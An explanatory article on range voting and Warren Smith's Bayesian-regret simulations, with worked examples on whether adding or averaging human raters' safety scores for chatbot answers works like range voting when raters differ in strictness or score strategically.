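# Range voting, Bayesian regret and the pooling of safety ratings from strategic raters

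## What are range voting, Bayesian regret and pooled safety ratings?

Range voting, also called score voting, is a voting method in which each voter gives every option a score within fixed limits, such as marks out of ten, and the option with the highest total wins. Much of the case for it rests on a computer study by the mathematician Warren Smith (2000), *Range voting*, which simulated elections under 31 voting systems. Range voting had the lowest Bayesian regret, both with honest and with strategic voters. Bayesian regret measures how much total satisfaction is lost under a voting method.

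AI developers also ask people to score the safety of a chatbot's answer within fixed limits, such as 0 to 10, and then add or average the scores. The arithmetic is the same as in range voting. It is much less clear whether Smith's result is a reason to pool safety ratings this way, because raters hold different standards and some may adjust their scores to get the outcome they want.

### Range voting and its rivals

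Smith's definition lets a voter give each candidate any number between −1 and +1. A scale of 0 to 10 would produce the same winner, because stretching and shifting every ballot in the same way doesn't change the order of the totals. A voter's utility for an outcome is a number measuring how good it is for that voter, or in that voter's eyes. If everyone honestly wrote down their utilities, with no upper limit, the candidate with the most total utility would always win. But a single liar could then decide the election by claiming an enormous utility, so Smith rules out unlimited scores.

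Several rival methods also add up points from ballots and differ from range voting only in what a voter may write on the ballot. Under plurality, the usual method in English-speaking countries, the voter gives one point to only one candidate. Under approval voting, the voter may give one point each to as many candidates as they like. In a Borda count, the voter ranks the candidates, and each candidate earns points by rank. With four candidates, first place earns 3 points, second 2, third 1 and last 0.

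Instant-runoff voting (the Hare rule) also starts from rankings, but eliminates candidates one at a time. The candidate with the fewest first places drops out, that candidate's ballots pass to their next choice, and the count repeats until one candidate is left. Condorcet methods use the rankings to compare every pair of candidates head to head. A candidate who beats all the others is the Condorcet winner and wins the election. The methods differ in what they do when no such candidate exists.

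These rules can elect different candidates for the same voters. The reference article *Voting Methods* has an example with 21 voters and four candidates. Eight voters rank A first, more than any other candidate, so plurality elects A, although the other 13 voters all rank A last. The Borda count elects B, with 44 points to 38 for C. Yet C beats every other candidate head to head, including B by 11 votes to 10. Applying instant-runoff to these ballots also gives B. The ballots don't determine whom range voting would elect, because a ranking does not record how strongly a voter feels. A voter who ranks A over B over C over D could score them 10, 9, 8 and 0, or 10, 2, 1 and 0.

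### Utility and regret

Smith counts an outcome as best for society when it has the largest sum of utilities over all voters. Regret is the distance between that outcome and the one the voting method delivers. Write U(x) for the total utility of option x, summed over the voters. Then the Bayesian regret of a method M is

regret(M) = E[ max U(x) − U(winner under M) ]

where the maximum runs over all the options on the ballot and E stands for the average over a great many elections with randomly generated voters. Regret is never negative. It is zero only if the method always finds the best option.

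In a small example, three raters must choose which of three draft answers an AI system should release. Their utilities for releasing each answer are as follows.

| | Output A | Output B | Output C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Rater 2 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| Rater 3 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Total | 18 | 21 | 11 |
| Regret if released | 3 | 0 | 10 |

B is the best choice. A method that releases A has a regret of 3, and one that releases C has a regret of 10.

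Raw regret grows with the number of voters and with the units of utility, so figures from different studies do not line up. A rescaled version, voter satisfaction efficiency, gets round this:

voter satisfaction efficiency = 1 − regret(method) / regret(random winner)

A perfect method scores 1, or 100%, and picking the winner at random scores 0. In the table, a random pick has an average regret of (3 + 0 + 10) / 3, or about 4.33. If every election looked like this one, a method that always chose A would have an efficiency of 1 − 3/4.33, or about 31%.

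The measure is older than Smith's study. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, cites his 1955 paper for arguments that social utility should be the average of individual utilities. With a fixed number of people, the option with the highest average also has the highest sum. In the late 1970s Robert Weber used the idea to measure voting systems. His papers, as excerpted by endolith in *Some quotes from Weber (1978)*, define a system's "effectiveness" as its gain in expected total utility over a typical candidate, divided by the largest possible gain. This is the same ratio as voter satisfaction efficiency, in the limit of a very large electorate. Weber found that with two candidates, and utilities that are independent and uniformly random, every voting system is about 81.65% effective. Even a straight majority vote falls short of 100% because a majority that hardly cares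 can outvote a minority that cares a great deal.

Bordley (1983), in *A Pragmatic Method for Evaluating Election Schemes through Simulation*, simulated six election systems and judged approval voting a good one for mass elections. Merrill (1984), in *A comparison of efficiency of multicandidate electoral systems*, compared seven on how often they elected the Condorcet winner and on "social-utility efficiency", and found that plurality did badly on both measures while Borda did well. Smith, who credits Bordley and Harsanyi with the idea of using regret to measure quality, objects that Bordley and Merrill simulated only honest voters and that none of the earlier studies included range voting.

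### How people rate safety, and what happens to the ratings

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes a human evaluation using 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour from ChatGPT's traffic. Three to five reviewers judged each comparison. They saw the prompt with two models' answers and scored each answer 0 (unsafe), 1 (borderline unsafe), 2 (borderline safe) or 3 (safe). They used their own judgement, without seeing OpenAI's safety policy.

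In some other projects, every rater scores every item, so the data look like a set of ballots. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists each rate 360 chatbot answers to invented mental-health prompts on eight 5-point scales, after a joint 90-minute calibration session. For *PluriHarms* (2026), 100 people each rated the same 150 prompts, which were users' requests rather than a model's answers, from 0 to 100 for harmfulness, so a high score means danger. When only a few of the reviewers rate each item, two answers may well be scored by different people, which does not happen to candidates in an election.

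In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) distinguish crowd raters from trained raters. Crowd raters use their own judgment to grade harm on a scale such as 0 to 4, while trained raters apply written guidelines and answer only "safe" or "unsafe". The examples below use a safety score from 0 to 10, where higher means safer.

How the developer uses the scores matters at least as much as how they were collected. One use is to pick the best of several answers from their ratings. This is an election in which the answers are the candidates, and B wins with the scores in the table. Yuan and colleagues also had their reviewers choose between the two answers, but the reviewers directly named the one that better balanced helpfulness against harm, without any adding of scores.

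A threshold decision depends on whether one output's pooled score reaches a fixed line, and it doesn't require comparing that output with any other. If the table's numbers are safety scores and the line is an average of 7, B passes with exactly 7 and A fails with 6. A developer can also apply the line before pooling, as Yuan and colleagues did when they counted any single rating of 2 or 3 as "safe". The order can change the result. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 on their scale give two votes for safe and one against, but the average of 1.67 would fall short of a line at 2.

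The remaining use of ratings is in training, where the score becomes part of the reward that shapes a model's future behaviour. In Yuan and colleagues' training method, each answer gets a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is h × s. An answer with a helpfulness of 0.8 gets a reward of 0.8 if it is perfectly safe, 0.4 if its safety score is 0.5, and 0 if its safety score is 0. Because the method doesn't pick a winning answer or apply a pass mark, the size of each gap between scores matters. The safety scores come from a reward model, a program that grades answers, in this case against a written policy. Other reward models learn from people's ratings, and Mishra and colleagues warn that such a model may poorly represent how different groups of raters grade severity.

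### Strictness, spread and strategy

In the table, Rater 3 scores each output one point higher than Rater 2. If these are safety scores, the two raters differ in strictness, a rater's tendency to score everything lower or higher than other raters do. If Rater 3 adopted Rater 2's standard, every total would drop by one and B would still win the choice among outputs, but B's average would fall from 7 to 6.67 and it would fail the threshold. Real gaps can be larger. On one of the 5-point scales that Jafari and colleagues used, which measures how clearly an answer marks the chatbot's limits, the most lenient psychiatrist averaged 3.82 and the strictest 2.13.

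Spread is how much of the scale a rater uses to express a given difference. Two raters may agree that one answer is somewhat safer than another, but one scores them 8 and 6 while the other scores them 10 and 2. In a sum, the second rater adds four times as much to the gap between the two answers. Rater 1 puts nine points between A and C, whereas Rater 2 never puts more than three between any two outputs. Rater 1 may see a graver danger in C or may just like the ends of the scale, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

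A voter can remove both differences by scaled scoring, which means stretching the scores so that the best option gets the maximum and the worst gets the minimum. Raters 2 and 3 would then submit identical ballots, with 0 for A, 10 for B and about 3.3 for C. The "honest" range voters in Smith's simulations vote this way. Scaling works well enough in an election, but it would fail badly in a threshold decision, because three dangerous outputs that deserve 1, 2 and 3 would get 0, 5 and 10.

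Strategic scoring means reporting scores that differ from one's real assessment to influence the result. Rater 1, who likes A best, could report a 0 for B instead of a 6, and A would win by 18 to 15. A rule is strategyproof if no one can gain by misreporting, so adding up scores is not strategyproof.

### Where elections and safety ratings part

The regret simulations compare the winner of an election with the best option on the ballot. A single output judged on its own is the only option, so its regret is zero however dangerous it is. One could treat the decision as an election between releasing the output and withholding it, but calculating regret would then require the raters' utilities for withholding, which a safety score does not record.

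The simulations also assume that one voter's utility is comparable with another's. Smith's program generates the utilities itself, in the simplest version as random numbers between 0 and 1, so a tenth of a point means the same for every voter. According to Harsanyi, utilities must all be in the same units to be summed, but they need not start from the same zero. So when choosing among outputs that every rater has scored, differences in how strict the raters are do not affect the result, but differences in how widely they spread their scores can distort it. Deciding whether an output passes a threshold also requires a common zero.

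Safety raters can disagree even about what the scale means. In the study by Jafari and colleagues, the strictest psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 on the scale for marking limits, and explained in an interview that an answer earned a high grade only if it explicitly reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. The most lenient psychiatrist thought it enough for an answer to suggest professional help and not pose as therapy, and spread the scores over 3, 4 and 5. The rating model that Mishra and colleagues propose allows for such disagreement. It assumes that each item has an underlying severity, which each rater perceives through their own function and then converts to a number on the scale. Two raters can therefore differ in what they perceive or in how they convert it to a number, and a low score looks the same in both cases.

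## What did the regret simulations find?

The regrets in Smith's study depend largely on the voters' utilities and how the voters turn them into ballots, both of which the program had to make up.

### How the program made its voters

When the utilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, the program draws each one independently. Voters then have no tastes in common, so one candidate is better than another only by chance.

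Smith also built utilities from political issues. The program gave every voter and candidate a random position between −1 and +1 on each of one, two, three or four issues. It multiplied the voter's position by the candidate's on each issue, added up the products, and then added another random number between −1 and +1. On a single issue, a voter at 0.5 gets 0.4 from a candidate at 0.8 and −0.4 from a candidate at −0.8, before the random number is added. The program then rescaled all the results to fit between 0 and 1. As the number of issues grows, these utilities increasingly resemble independent draws from a normal distribution (the bell curve), which Smith used as a sixth source of utilities.

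The simulations combined the six sources with electorates of 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 voters and with two to five candidates, giving 144 settings. For each setting, the program ran between 666,666 elections (with 200 voters) and 20 million (with five voters). Smith puts the statistical error in each regret below 0.3%, so chance explains very little of the difference between methods, and the doubts about the results concern the assumptions.

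The 31 "voting systems" include only 15 distinct methods, among them range, approval, plurality, Borda, instant-runoff and several Condorcet methods. Another 13 are versions of these methods with strategic rather than honest voters. The remaining three are a perfect benchmark that always elects the best candidate and two deliberately bad systems, one that elects a random candidate and one that elects the worst. The "Condorcet" figures below are for a version that elects the candidate who comes closest to beating all the others head to head if no one does.

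### What honest and strategic voters write

On a scale of 0 to 10, the scaled score that an honest range voter gives a candidate with utility U is

score = 10 × (U − lowest utility) / (highest utility − lowest utility)

Honest range voting produces regret only because voters stretch their utilities to fill the 0 to 10 scale. If they reported their utilities unscaled, the best candidate would always win. A voter whose utilities run from 0.45 to 0.55 fills the same scale as one whose utilities run from 0 to 1, so the first voter's slight preferences get ten times as much weight per unit of utility as the second's.

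Strategic voters also look at pre-election polls. The table shows one voter's ballots, based on example utilities from Smith. The candidates are in poll order, with A leading and B second.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 3 | 9 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Honest range ballot | 3.3 | 10 | 1.1 | 5.6 | 0 |
| Strategic range ballot | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Strategic Borda ballot | 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

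On the strategic range ballot, the voter gives the maximum score, 10, to the better of the two frontrunners, B, and the minimum, 0, to the other, A. The voter then takes the remaining candidates in poll order, giving each a 10 if its utility is above the average for the candidates already scored and a 0 if it is below. C's utility is 1, below the average of 6 for A and B, so C gets 0. D's utility is 5, above the average of about 4.3 for A, B and C, so D gets 10. E's utility is 0, below the average for the other four, so E gets 0.

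The reasoning behind the rule is that a single ballot matters only if it makes or breaks a tie. Let x be the scores on the ballot and P(a,b) the voter's estimate of how likely a and b are to tie for first place. The best ballot is the one that maximises

Σ (U(a) − U(b)) × (x(a) − x(b)) × P(a,b)

over all pairs of candidates. Each score enters this sum multiplied by a fixed amount, so the voter can always do as well by moving it to one end of the scale as by leaving it in the middle. In a large election a tie between the two frontrunners is vastly more likely than any other, a tie involving the third candidate comes next, and so on, which is why the voter works down the polls. Smith assumes that each further candidate is equally likely to tie with any of those ahead. Raising that candidate's score then helps the voter exactly when the candidate is better than their average.

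The argument depends on a large electorate, though Smith used the same rule for panels of five. It also depends on polls, and the simulations assume that candidate 1 is leading and candidate 2 is second. A voter without polls does best to give the maximum score to every candidate they rate above their own average for the field, and the minimum to the rest. In the example, the average is 3.6 and this rule gives the same ballot. Smith lists this behaviour as "honest approval voting", but a strategic range voter who knew nothing about the other votes would score the same way. People who rate AI outputs separately and never see one another's scores are closer to this case than to that of a voter with polls.

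### The regrets

These are the results for five candidates in two of the settings. The efficiency column gives voter satisfaction efficiency for the first setting.

| Method and voters | Regret: 20 voters, random utilities | Efficiency | Regret: 50 voters, two issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range, honest | 0.049 | 97% | 0.054 |
| Borda, honest | 0.131 | 91% | 0.101 |
| Approval, honest | 0.206 | 86% | 0.165 |
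| Condorcet, honest | 0.222 | 85% | 0.146 |
| Range, strategic | 0.316 | 79% | 0.231 |
| Instant-runoff, honest | 0.323 | 78% | 0.238 |
| Plurality, honest | 0.486 | 68% | 0.379 |
| Borda, strategic | 0.702 | 53% | 0.484 |
| Condorcet, strategic | 0.863 | 43% | 0.590 |
| Plurality or instant-runoff, strategic | 0.915 | 39% | 0.611 |
| Random winner | 1.502 | 0% | 1.005 |

Range voting has the lowest regret among both the honest rows and the strategic rows. Smith says the same holds in all 144 settings, although in the quarter of them with only two candidates, range voting only ties with the other serious methods. Borda comes second in both groups, but according to the web page *Why range voting is "uniquely best" among all common proposals*, it is far down the list in many of the other tables.

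Strategic voting does range voting a lot of harm, multiplying its regret by about 6.4 in the first setting and 4.3 in the second. Plurality's regret less than doubles, but only because it was already large. In the first setting, strategy adds 0.27 to range voting's regret, 0.43 to plurality's and 0.64 to Condorcet's. Range voting still has the lowest regret because its regret starts so low and rises the least, but it loses nearly a fifth of its efficiency.

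Strategic range voting therefore does worse than honest Condorcet voting, with a regret of 0.316 against 0.222. Smith concedes that if voters believed honesty was the best policy under a Condorcet method, but knew how to exaggerate under range voting, the Condorcet method would be the better choice, with a regret up to 30% lower. Smith calls such voters deluded, but admits to having once held the same belief.

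People might rank honestly without being deluded, because working out a better ranking is too much trouble or because they don't care enough about the result. The simulations compare methods as if people behave the same way under each. On that assumption, range voting is best both when everyone is honest and when everyone is strategic. But someone choosing between asking raters for scores and asking them for rankings needs to know whether they would be equally honest with both, which the simulations don't test.

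The gap also depends on the range voters' strategy. If they have no polls and go by their own average, the relevant regret figure is that of honest approval voting, which is 0.206 in the first setting, slightly better than honest Condorcet, and 0.165 in the second, slightly worse.

The writer William Poundstone, in a passage reproduced in *Bayesian Regrets shown graphically*, considered the setting with 200 voters, five candidates and two issues the most realistic. In that setting, range voting with strategic voters beat instant-runoff with honest voters, though Poundstone notes that this was not true in every setting. According to Smith, honest instant-runoff was ahead by 4–6% with three candidates and either random or normally distributed utilities. *Range voting with mixtures of honest and strategic voters* reports that range voting also ranks first when the electorate includes both kinds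 of voter.

### The number of options and the size of the panel

Honest range voting produces less regret as the number of candidates grows, while most of the other methods produce more. With 20 voters and random utilities, range voting's regret falls from 0.142 with two candidates to 0.093 with three, 0.067 with four and 0.049 with five. Between two and five candidates, honest plurality's regret rises from 0.142 to 0.486 and honest Condorcet's from 0.142 to 0.222.

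Honest range voting's regret falls with more candidates because stretching the scores to fill the scale changes them less. When a voter's utilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, the best of five is likely to be close to 1 and the worst close to 0, so scaling changes little. With three candidates, the best might be 0.6 and the worst 0.4, so scaling changes a lot. Strategic range voting gets no such benefit, and its regret rises from 0.142 to 0.316. The large advantage of honest range voting in the table therefore applies to choices among several options that differ widely in value to each voter, which may not be true of three drafts from the same chatbot.

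Most panels of safety raters are closer in size to five people than to 200. In Smith's simulations with five voters, four candidates and random utilities, range voting had a Bayesian regret of 0.031 with honest voters and 0.147 with strategic voters. The figures for plurality were 0.175 and 0.354. With 200 voters, range voting's regret was 0.215 with honest voters and 0.854 with strategic voters.

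In this model the gaps between the candidates' totals grow roughly with the square root of the number of voters, so the larger regret figures don't mean that large electorates choose badly. A random winner among four candidates has a regret of about 0.67 with five voters and 4.2 with 200. (With five voters, each candidate's total is the sum of five random numbers and has a standard deviation of 0.65, and the best of four such totals beats the average by about 1.03 standard deviations.) Measured against a random winner, honest range voting is about 95% efficient in both cases. Strategic range voting is about 78% efficient with five voters and 80% with 200, so the number of voters makes hardly any difference to efficiency.

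A method can have an efficiency of 95% and still pick the best option less than 95% of the time, because picking a close second loses very little. Smith (2007), in *Ants, Bees, and Computers agree Range Voting is best single-winner system*, counted how often each method elected the best candidate in a harder test with 5,123 honest voters, 20 candidates and normally distributed utilities. Range voting did so 81% of the time, approval voting 45%, plurality 19% and a random pick 5%. Only 32% of the elections had a Condorcet winner, who was the best candidate in 77% of those elections.

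### Why strategic range voting did comparatively well

Smith calls strategic range voters "astoundingly honest", meaning that they seldom reverse their true order of preference. They never do so with two or three candidates. With four candidates and random utilities, about one strategic voter in 36 scores a worse candidate above a better one, and with five candidates about one in 15 does.

A reversal requires unusual utilities, such as 0, 9, 100 and 11 for the candidates in poll order. The voter gives the second candidate the maximum score for beating the first, and gives the third the maximum too. The average utility of the first three is about 36, so the fourth candidate gets the minimum, even though the voter prefers the fourth to the second. Smith also tried a simpler rule with a fixed cut-off halfway between the utilities of the two frontrunners. This rule can never reverse a preference,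 and its regret was within about 1% of the running-average rule's.

A ranked ballot restricts a strategic voter more than a range ballot does. In the worked example, the voter wants to hurt A, the frontrunner they like less, as much as possible. A Borda ballot has only one last place, so the voter can put A there only by ranking C and E, whom they like even less, above A. On a range ballot, the voter can give A, C and E all 0, which hurts A without placing C or E above A.

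The strategic ballot does lose the size of the differences between candidates. B has a utility of 9 and D has 5, yet both get a score of 10. This does limited damage in an election with many voters, because their cut-offs differ and the totals recover some of the information missing from each ballot.

### Voters who misjudge their own interests

After reading an early version of the study, the political scientist Steven Brams objected that range voting might work well with informed voters but not with the many who know little about the candidates. Smith responded by adding "ignorance" to the program. Voters then acted on utilities that contained random errors, while the program still measured regret with the true ones. The errors were normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.49 or 0.99, which is large given that random numbers between 0 and 1 have a standard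 deviation of only 0.29. In one version the errors were equally large for all candidates, and in the other some candidates were harder to judge.

With 200 voters, four candidates and random utilities, the larger amount of noise had these effects:

| Method and voters | Regret without noise | Regret with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Range, honest | 0.215 | 3.123 |
| Plurality, honest | 1.259 | 3.388 |
| Range, strategic | 0.854 | 3.285 |
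| Plurality, strategic | 2.323 | 3.685 |

A random winner has a regret of about 4.2 in both columns, because it ignores the ballots. Range voting still had the lowest regret for both honest and strategic voters, here and in all the other noisy runs, but its lead nearly vanished. Honest plurality had 5.8 times the regret of honest range voting without the noise and only 1.08 times with it. The choice among serious methods hardly matters when voters know this little. Smith found that the highest regret among them was within a factor of about 1.3 of the lowest, compared with about 10 without the noise. Strategy also mattered much less, adding only about 5% to range voting's regret.

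The 200 voters can't average out their errors because, in this model, they have almost nothing to agree about. Each candidate's total is a sum of 200 unrelated tastes. These totals typically lie only about 4 points from their average, while the errors in a total have a standard deviation of 14. If all 200 voters had been worse off by 0.5 under one candidate, that candidate's total would have been 100 points lower, and the noise could hardly have hidden the difference. Safety raters trying to detect the same hazard are in a better position than these voters, as long as their mistakes are independent. Smith didn't simulate elections in which everyone makes the same mistake about a candidate, reasoning that shared errors would add to the noise without changing the order of the methods.

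### From 144 settings to 720

Later accounts of the study give more settings than the original 144. In the 2007 paper, Smith says that range voting was best, or tied for best, in all 720 settings, a total he gets by multiplying four candidate counts, six electorate sizes, six sources of utilities and five levels of ignorance. But the 2000 paper describes noisy runs only for 200 voters, which would add 96 settings, for a total of 240.

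Smith restated the case in 2023, repeating the figure of 720 and giving two reasons for the result. First, an honest range ballot resembles a statement of the voter's utilities, apart from the limits on the scores. Second, a strategic range ballot is close to an approval ballot, and Smith considers approval voting unusually resistant to strategy.

Whether there were 240 or 720 settings, they amount to fewer independent tests than that, because they all share the same model of strategy and every issue-based setting multiplies positions to get utilities. When Smith later changed only the way utilities were calculated, range voting no longer came first.

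### Models in which another method wins

A simulation can test only the methods that someone has programmed, so Smith (2008), in *The Best Rank-Order Voting System versus Range Voting*, tried to compare range voting mathematically with every possible method that uses rankings. This required a much narrower model, with a very large electorate and independent, normally distributed utilities. For three candidates, range voting had lower regret than any ranking method, whether the voters were honest or strategic. *Summary of W.D.Smith's most prominent "Best Voting Systems" theorems* extends the result to as many as 31 candidates for honest voters and nine for strategic ones.

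Even in this model, range voting is not the best method. Smith found another way of choosing a winner from ratings that does slightly better with three candidates, but only if more than about 91% of voters are honest. If all voters are strategic, this method turns into plurality voting.

*Best voting systems in D-dimensional politics models* (Smith, 2008) contains the result that goes against range voting. In its model, voters and candidates are points in a space of issues, and voters prefer candidates who are closer to them. Voters are most densely packed at the centre and thin out equally in every direction. If a boundary is drawn halfway between any two candidates, more than half of the voters are on the same side as the centre, and so are closer to the candidate nearer the centre. The candidate closest to the centre therefore beats every rival head to head. That candidate also has the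 highest total utility. As the number of honest voters grows, the regret of every Condorcet method therefore falls to zero, but honest range voting still elects the wrong candidate in some three-way races because voters in different places rescale their scores by different amounts.

The earlier simulations failed to show this because they multiplied the voter's position by the candidate's instead of measuring the distance between them. For a voter at 0.5 on a single issue, multiplication gives a candidate at 0.5 a utility of 0.25 and a candidate at 1 a utility of 0.5, so the voter prefers the more extreme candidate. By distance, the candidate at 0.5 is a perfect match. Smith thinks a realistic model would probably combine the two methods.

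The Condorcet result requires a perfectly round cloud of voters, and its proof assumes that they are honest. If the cloud is even slightly longer in one direction, Smith can construct candidates and utilities for which range voting has no regret and Condorcet methods do. In Smith's simulations, the Condorcet methods usually won only narrowly even with a perfectly round cloud, and usually lost when it was lopsided. The same paper includes a contrived case in which all the exaggeration comes from one side and taking the median score gives lower regret than taking the average. With strategic voters on all sides, the average generally did better.

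Smith also describes a model in which honest range voting is perfect. There are several yes-or-no issues, a candidate exists for every possible combination of answers, and a voter's utility for a candidate is the number of issues on which they agree. Every voter therefore agrees with one candidate on everything and with another on nothing, so all voters' utilities run from zero to the same maximum. Scaling then stretches everyone's scores equally, and the best candidate always gets the highest total. In a message to a voting-methods mailing list, Smith warned that results from issue-based models like these seem to depend sensitively on exactly how one defines the model.

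When a panel scores a handful of draft answers, scaling is not guaranteed to stretch every rater's scores equally. One rater may think that one draft is dangerous and the rest are fine, while a colleague sees almost no difference between them. With scaled scoring, both would use the full range from 0 to 10, and the colleague's slight preferences would count as much as the first rater's alarm.

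## Does the result hold under other models of strategy?

The pre-election polls in Smith's simulations always put candidate 1 first and candidate 2 second, whatever the voters think of them. Smith argues that any poll order is as likely as any other because the program treats all candidates alike when it generates utilities. But this holds only before the utilities are generated. Afterward, some candidates are more popular than others, and a real poll would tend to rank the popular ones higher.

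### Frontrunners picked without regard to merit

Meaningless polls hurt some methods much more than others. Smith's Theorem 8 covers six methods: plurality, instant-runoff, three methods based on head-to-head comparisons, and a "vote-and-a-half" method that gives one point to each voter's first choice and half a point to their second. If every voter puts the frontrunner they prefer first and, where the ballot allows it, the other frontrunner last, all six methods elect the frontrunner the majority prefers, so no other candidate can win.

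Unless there is a tie, more than half of the voters prefer the same frontrunner and put that candidate first. A candidate with more than half of the first places wins under plurality, beats every rival head to head and survives every round of instant-runoff. In the vote-and-a-half method, this candidate's points exceed half the number of voters, which is more than any candidate can get from half points alone.

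In effect, the voters hold a majority vote between two candidates picked at random and ignore the rest. In Smith's table of simulation results, with 20 voters, five candidates and random utilities, strategic plurality has a regret of 0.91522, almost the same as the 0.91523 for a majority vote between two random candidates.

Smith states the theorem for very large electorates, where ties practically never happen. With 20 voters, the two frontrunners tie in about 18% of elections, so a third candidate can win. The three head-to-head methods then do a little better than plurality, with regrets of 0.863, 0.863 and 0.754. A panel with an odd number of raters can't tie unless someone is indifferent, so the theorem holds even for a panel of three.

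In the earlier example, Rater 1's utilities for outputs A, B and C are 9, 6 and 0, Rater 2's are 4, 7 and 5, and Rater 3's are 5, 8 and 6. B has the highest total utility, 21, and C the lowest, 11. If all three raters believe the real contest is between A and C, then under plurality Rater 1 votes for A, while Raters 2 and 3 vote for C, which they slightly prefer to A. C wins with a regret of 10. Instant-runoff and the Condorcet methods also elect C, because two of the three raters strategically rank it first.

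Range voting avoids this problem because a voter can give the maximum score to a third option as well as to their preferred frontrunner. Each rater gives 10 to the frontrunner they prefer, 0 to the other, and 10 to B, which all three rate above the average of A and C. B wins with 30 points to C's 20 and A's 10.

The theorem is as much a consequence of the polls as of the supposed improvements on plurality, against which Smith calls it "very damning testimony". Another row of Smith's table gives a rough idea of what better polls would do. If the polls accurately reported first choices, the two candidates with the most first choices would be the frontrunners, and strategic plurality voters would elect whichever of them the majority preferred. This is the same as a plurality election followed by a runoff between the top two, which Smith simulated with honest voters. Its regret is 0.427, which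 is less than half of 0.915 and also lower than the 0.486 of honest plurality, so strategic voting would improve plurality if the polls were accurate.

With Smith's uninformative polls, strategic range voting leads strategic plurality by about 0.60 (a regret of 0.316 against 0.915). With the accurate polls, the lead would shrink to 0.11 if range voting's regret stayed the same. That regret would probably fall, since range voters can also use better polls, but Smith didn't simulate this. If it fell to 0.206, the figure for range voters who have no polls and go by their own average, the lead would be 0.22. On this rough reckoning, range voting would still be ahead when voters are strategic, but the uninformative polls account for 60% to 80% of its lead over plurality.

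Smith's assumption has some merit in national politics, where frontrunner status depends a lot on money and habit. Smith argues that in a three-candidate Borda election, the two candidates with the most advertising would be almost certain to win or come second, because voters would expect them to do well and vote accordingly. A panel comparing three drafts from a chatbot has no similar frontrunners, unless the raters have heard which draft the developer favours.

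Smith also argues that the simulations make the ranked methods look better than they are. The strategic voters under those methods place the two frontrunners first and last but rank everyone else honestly, and Smith conjectures that fully calculating voters would do more harm. Smith cites the Borda count as evidence, because the program includes both kinds of strategic voter for it. But the table shows the opposite. With 20 voters and five candidates, the partly honest Borda voters produce a regret of 1.209 and the fully calculating ones 0.702. In large elections, the difference between the two strategies doesn't matter for the methods covered by the theorem, since how voters rank the other candidates doesn't affect who wins. On a small panel, where ties are common, the regrets for those methods could be either too high or too low.

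The polls also determine how far strategic range voters depart from their true order of preference. Smith found that they seldom depart from it. *range voting harmful* (2024) gives the counterexample of a voter who prefers p to q, q to r and r to s, and who is nearly certain that the top two will be either p and q or r and s. This voter should give the maximum score to p and r and the minimum to q and s, which puts r above q. This can't happen in Smith's model, because a tie between the two poll leaders is always far more likely than any other tie.

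### One exaggerating rater

In the three-rater example, the outcome depends on who exaggerates and on what the others do.

| Scores submitted | A | B | C | Winner | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three report their utilities | 18 | 21 | 11 | B | 0 |
| Rater 1 gives 10, 0, 0; the others report their utilities | 19 | 15 | 11 | A | 3 |
| Rater 1 gives 10, 0, 0; the others use scaled scoring | 10 | 20 | 6.7 | B | 0 |
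| All three give 10 to outputs above their own average and 0 to the rest | 10 | 30 | 0 | B | 0 |

Rater 1 gains three points of utility by lying, and the other two lose three points each. The lie works because Raters 2 and 3 each put B only three points above A, whereas Rater 1 can put A ten points above B. If either of them stretches their scores to fill the scale, the lie fails. For example, if only Rater 2 does so, B wins by 18 to 15.

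Rater 1 also has to know that B is the rival to beat. Otherwise, Rater 1 would do best to go by their own average of 5 and give B a 10 as well. B would then win by 25 to 19, even if the others simply reported their utilities.

The voting reformer Terrill Bouricius, whom Smith quotes, objected to this dependence on knowledge. In one example, 98 ballots have been counted in an approval election, and the two remaining voters love Z and hate X. If the count so far is 61 for X, 60 for Y and 55 for Z, they should approve both Y and Z to stop X from winning. If it is 61 for Y, 60 for Z and 55 for X, they should approve only Z, who then wins. Without the count, they can't tell which ballot is right. Bouricius thought that these voters would vote honestly under instant-runoff and that it would therefore do better.

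Smith compared honest instant-runoff voters with range voters who base their scores on their own average. The range voters produced less regret in every simulation except some with only five voters. In those, instant-runoff was sometimes ahead, but by so little (0.0005 in one case) that the difference may have been chance. So with a panel of five raters who can't see one another's scores, range voting sometimes loses its large advantage and performs about as well as instant-runoff.

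### When only one side is strategic

Rater 1's lie is a small example of one-sided strategy, in which the supporters of one option exaggerate and everyone else is honest. In politics, this may not last, because the other side can see the exaggeration and start exaggerating too. But raters who score separately and never learn which output won can't respond this way.

Critics of range voting expected one-sided strategy to be its weak point. If more of Bush's voters than Gore's were strategic, for example, Bush would have a large and undeserved advantage. *Range voting with mixtures of honest and strategic voters (Executive Summary)* reports further simulations that included conditions designed to make this effect severe. Range voting still had lower regret than instant-runoff or the Condorcet methods. This is weaker support than the main tables because the summary ranks the methods without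 giving their regret values, and range voting could have stayed first while losing much of its lead.

Research on other voting methods suggests that a mixture of strategic and honest voters can be worse than having only one kind. *Welfare effects of strategic voting under scoring rules* (Ianovski, Teplova and Kuka, 2022) describes an earlier study by Chen and Yang of open primaries, where members of one party may vote on the other party's nominee. Total welfare was lowest when only these outside voters were strategic and highest when everybody was. When everybody was strategic, the party's own members responded to the outside voters by backing a more moderate candidate.

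Ianovski and colleagues simulated something close to a rating panel. One voter knows how all the others will vote and casts the ballot that serves them best, while the others vote honestly. They consider this realistic for a group of experts, because panellists can learn each other's intentions in casual conversation. They tested 15 methods that award points by rank, mostly with ten voters and between 3 and 100 candidates, and measured welfare by how highly the voters ranked the winner. The lone manipulator almost always lowered welfare.

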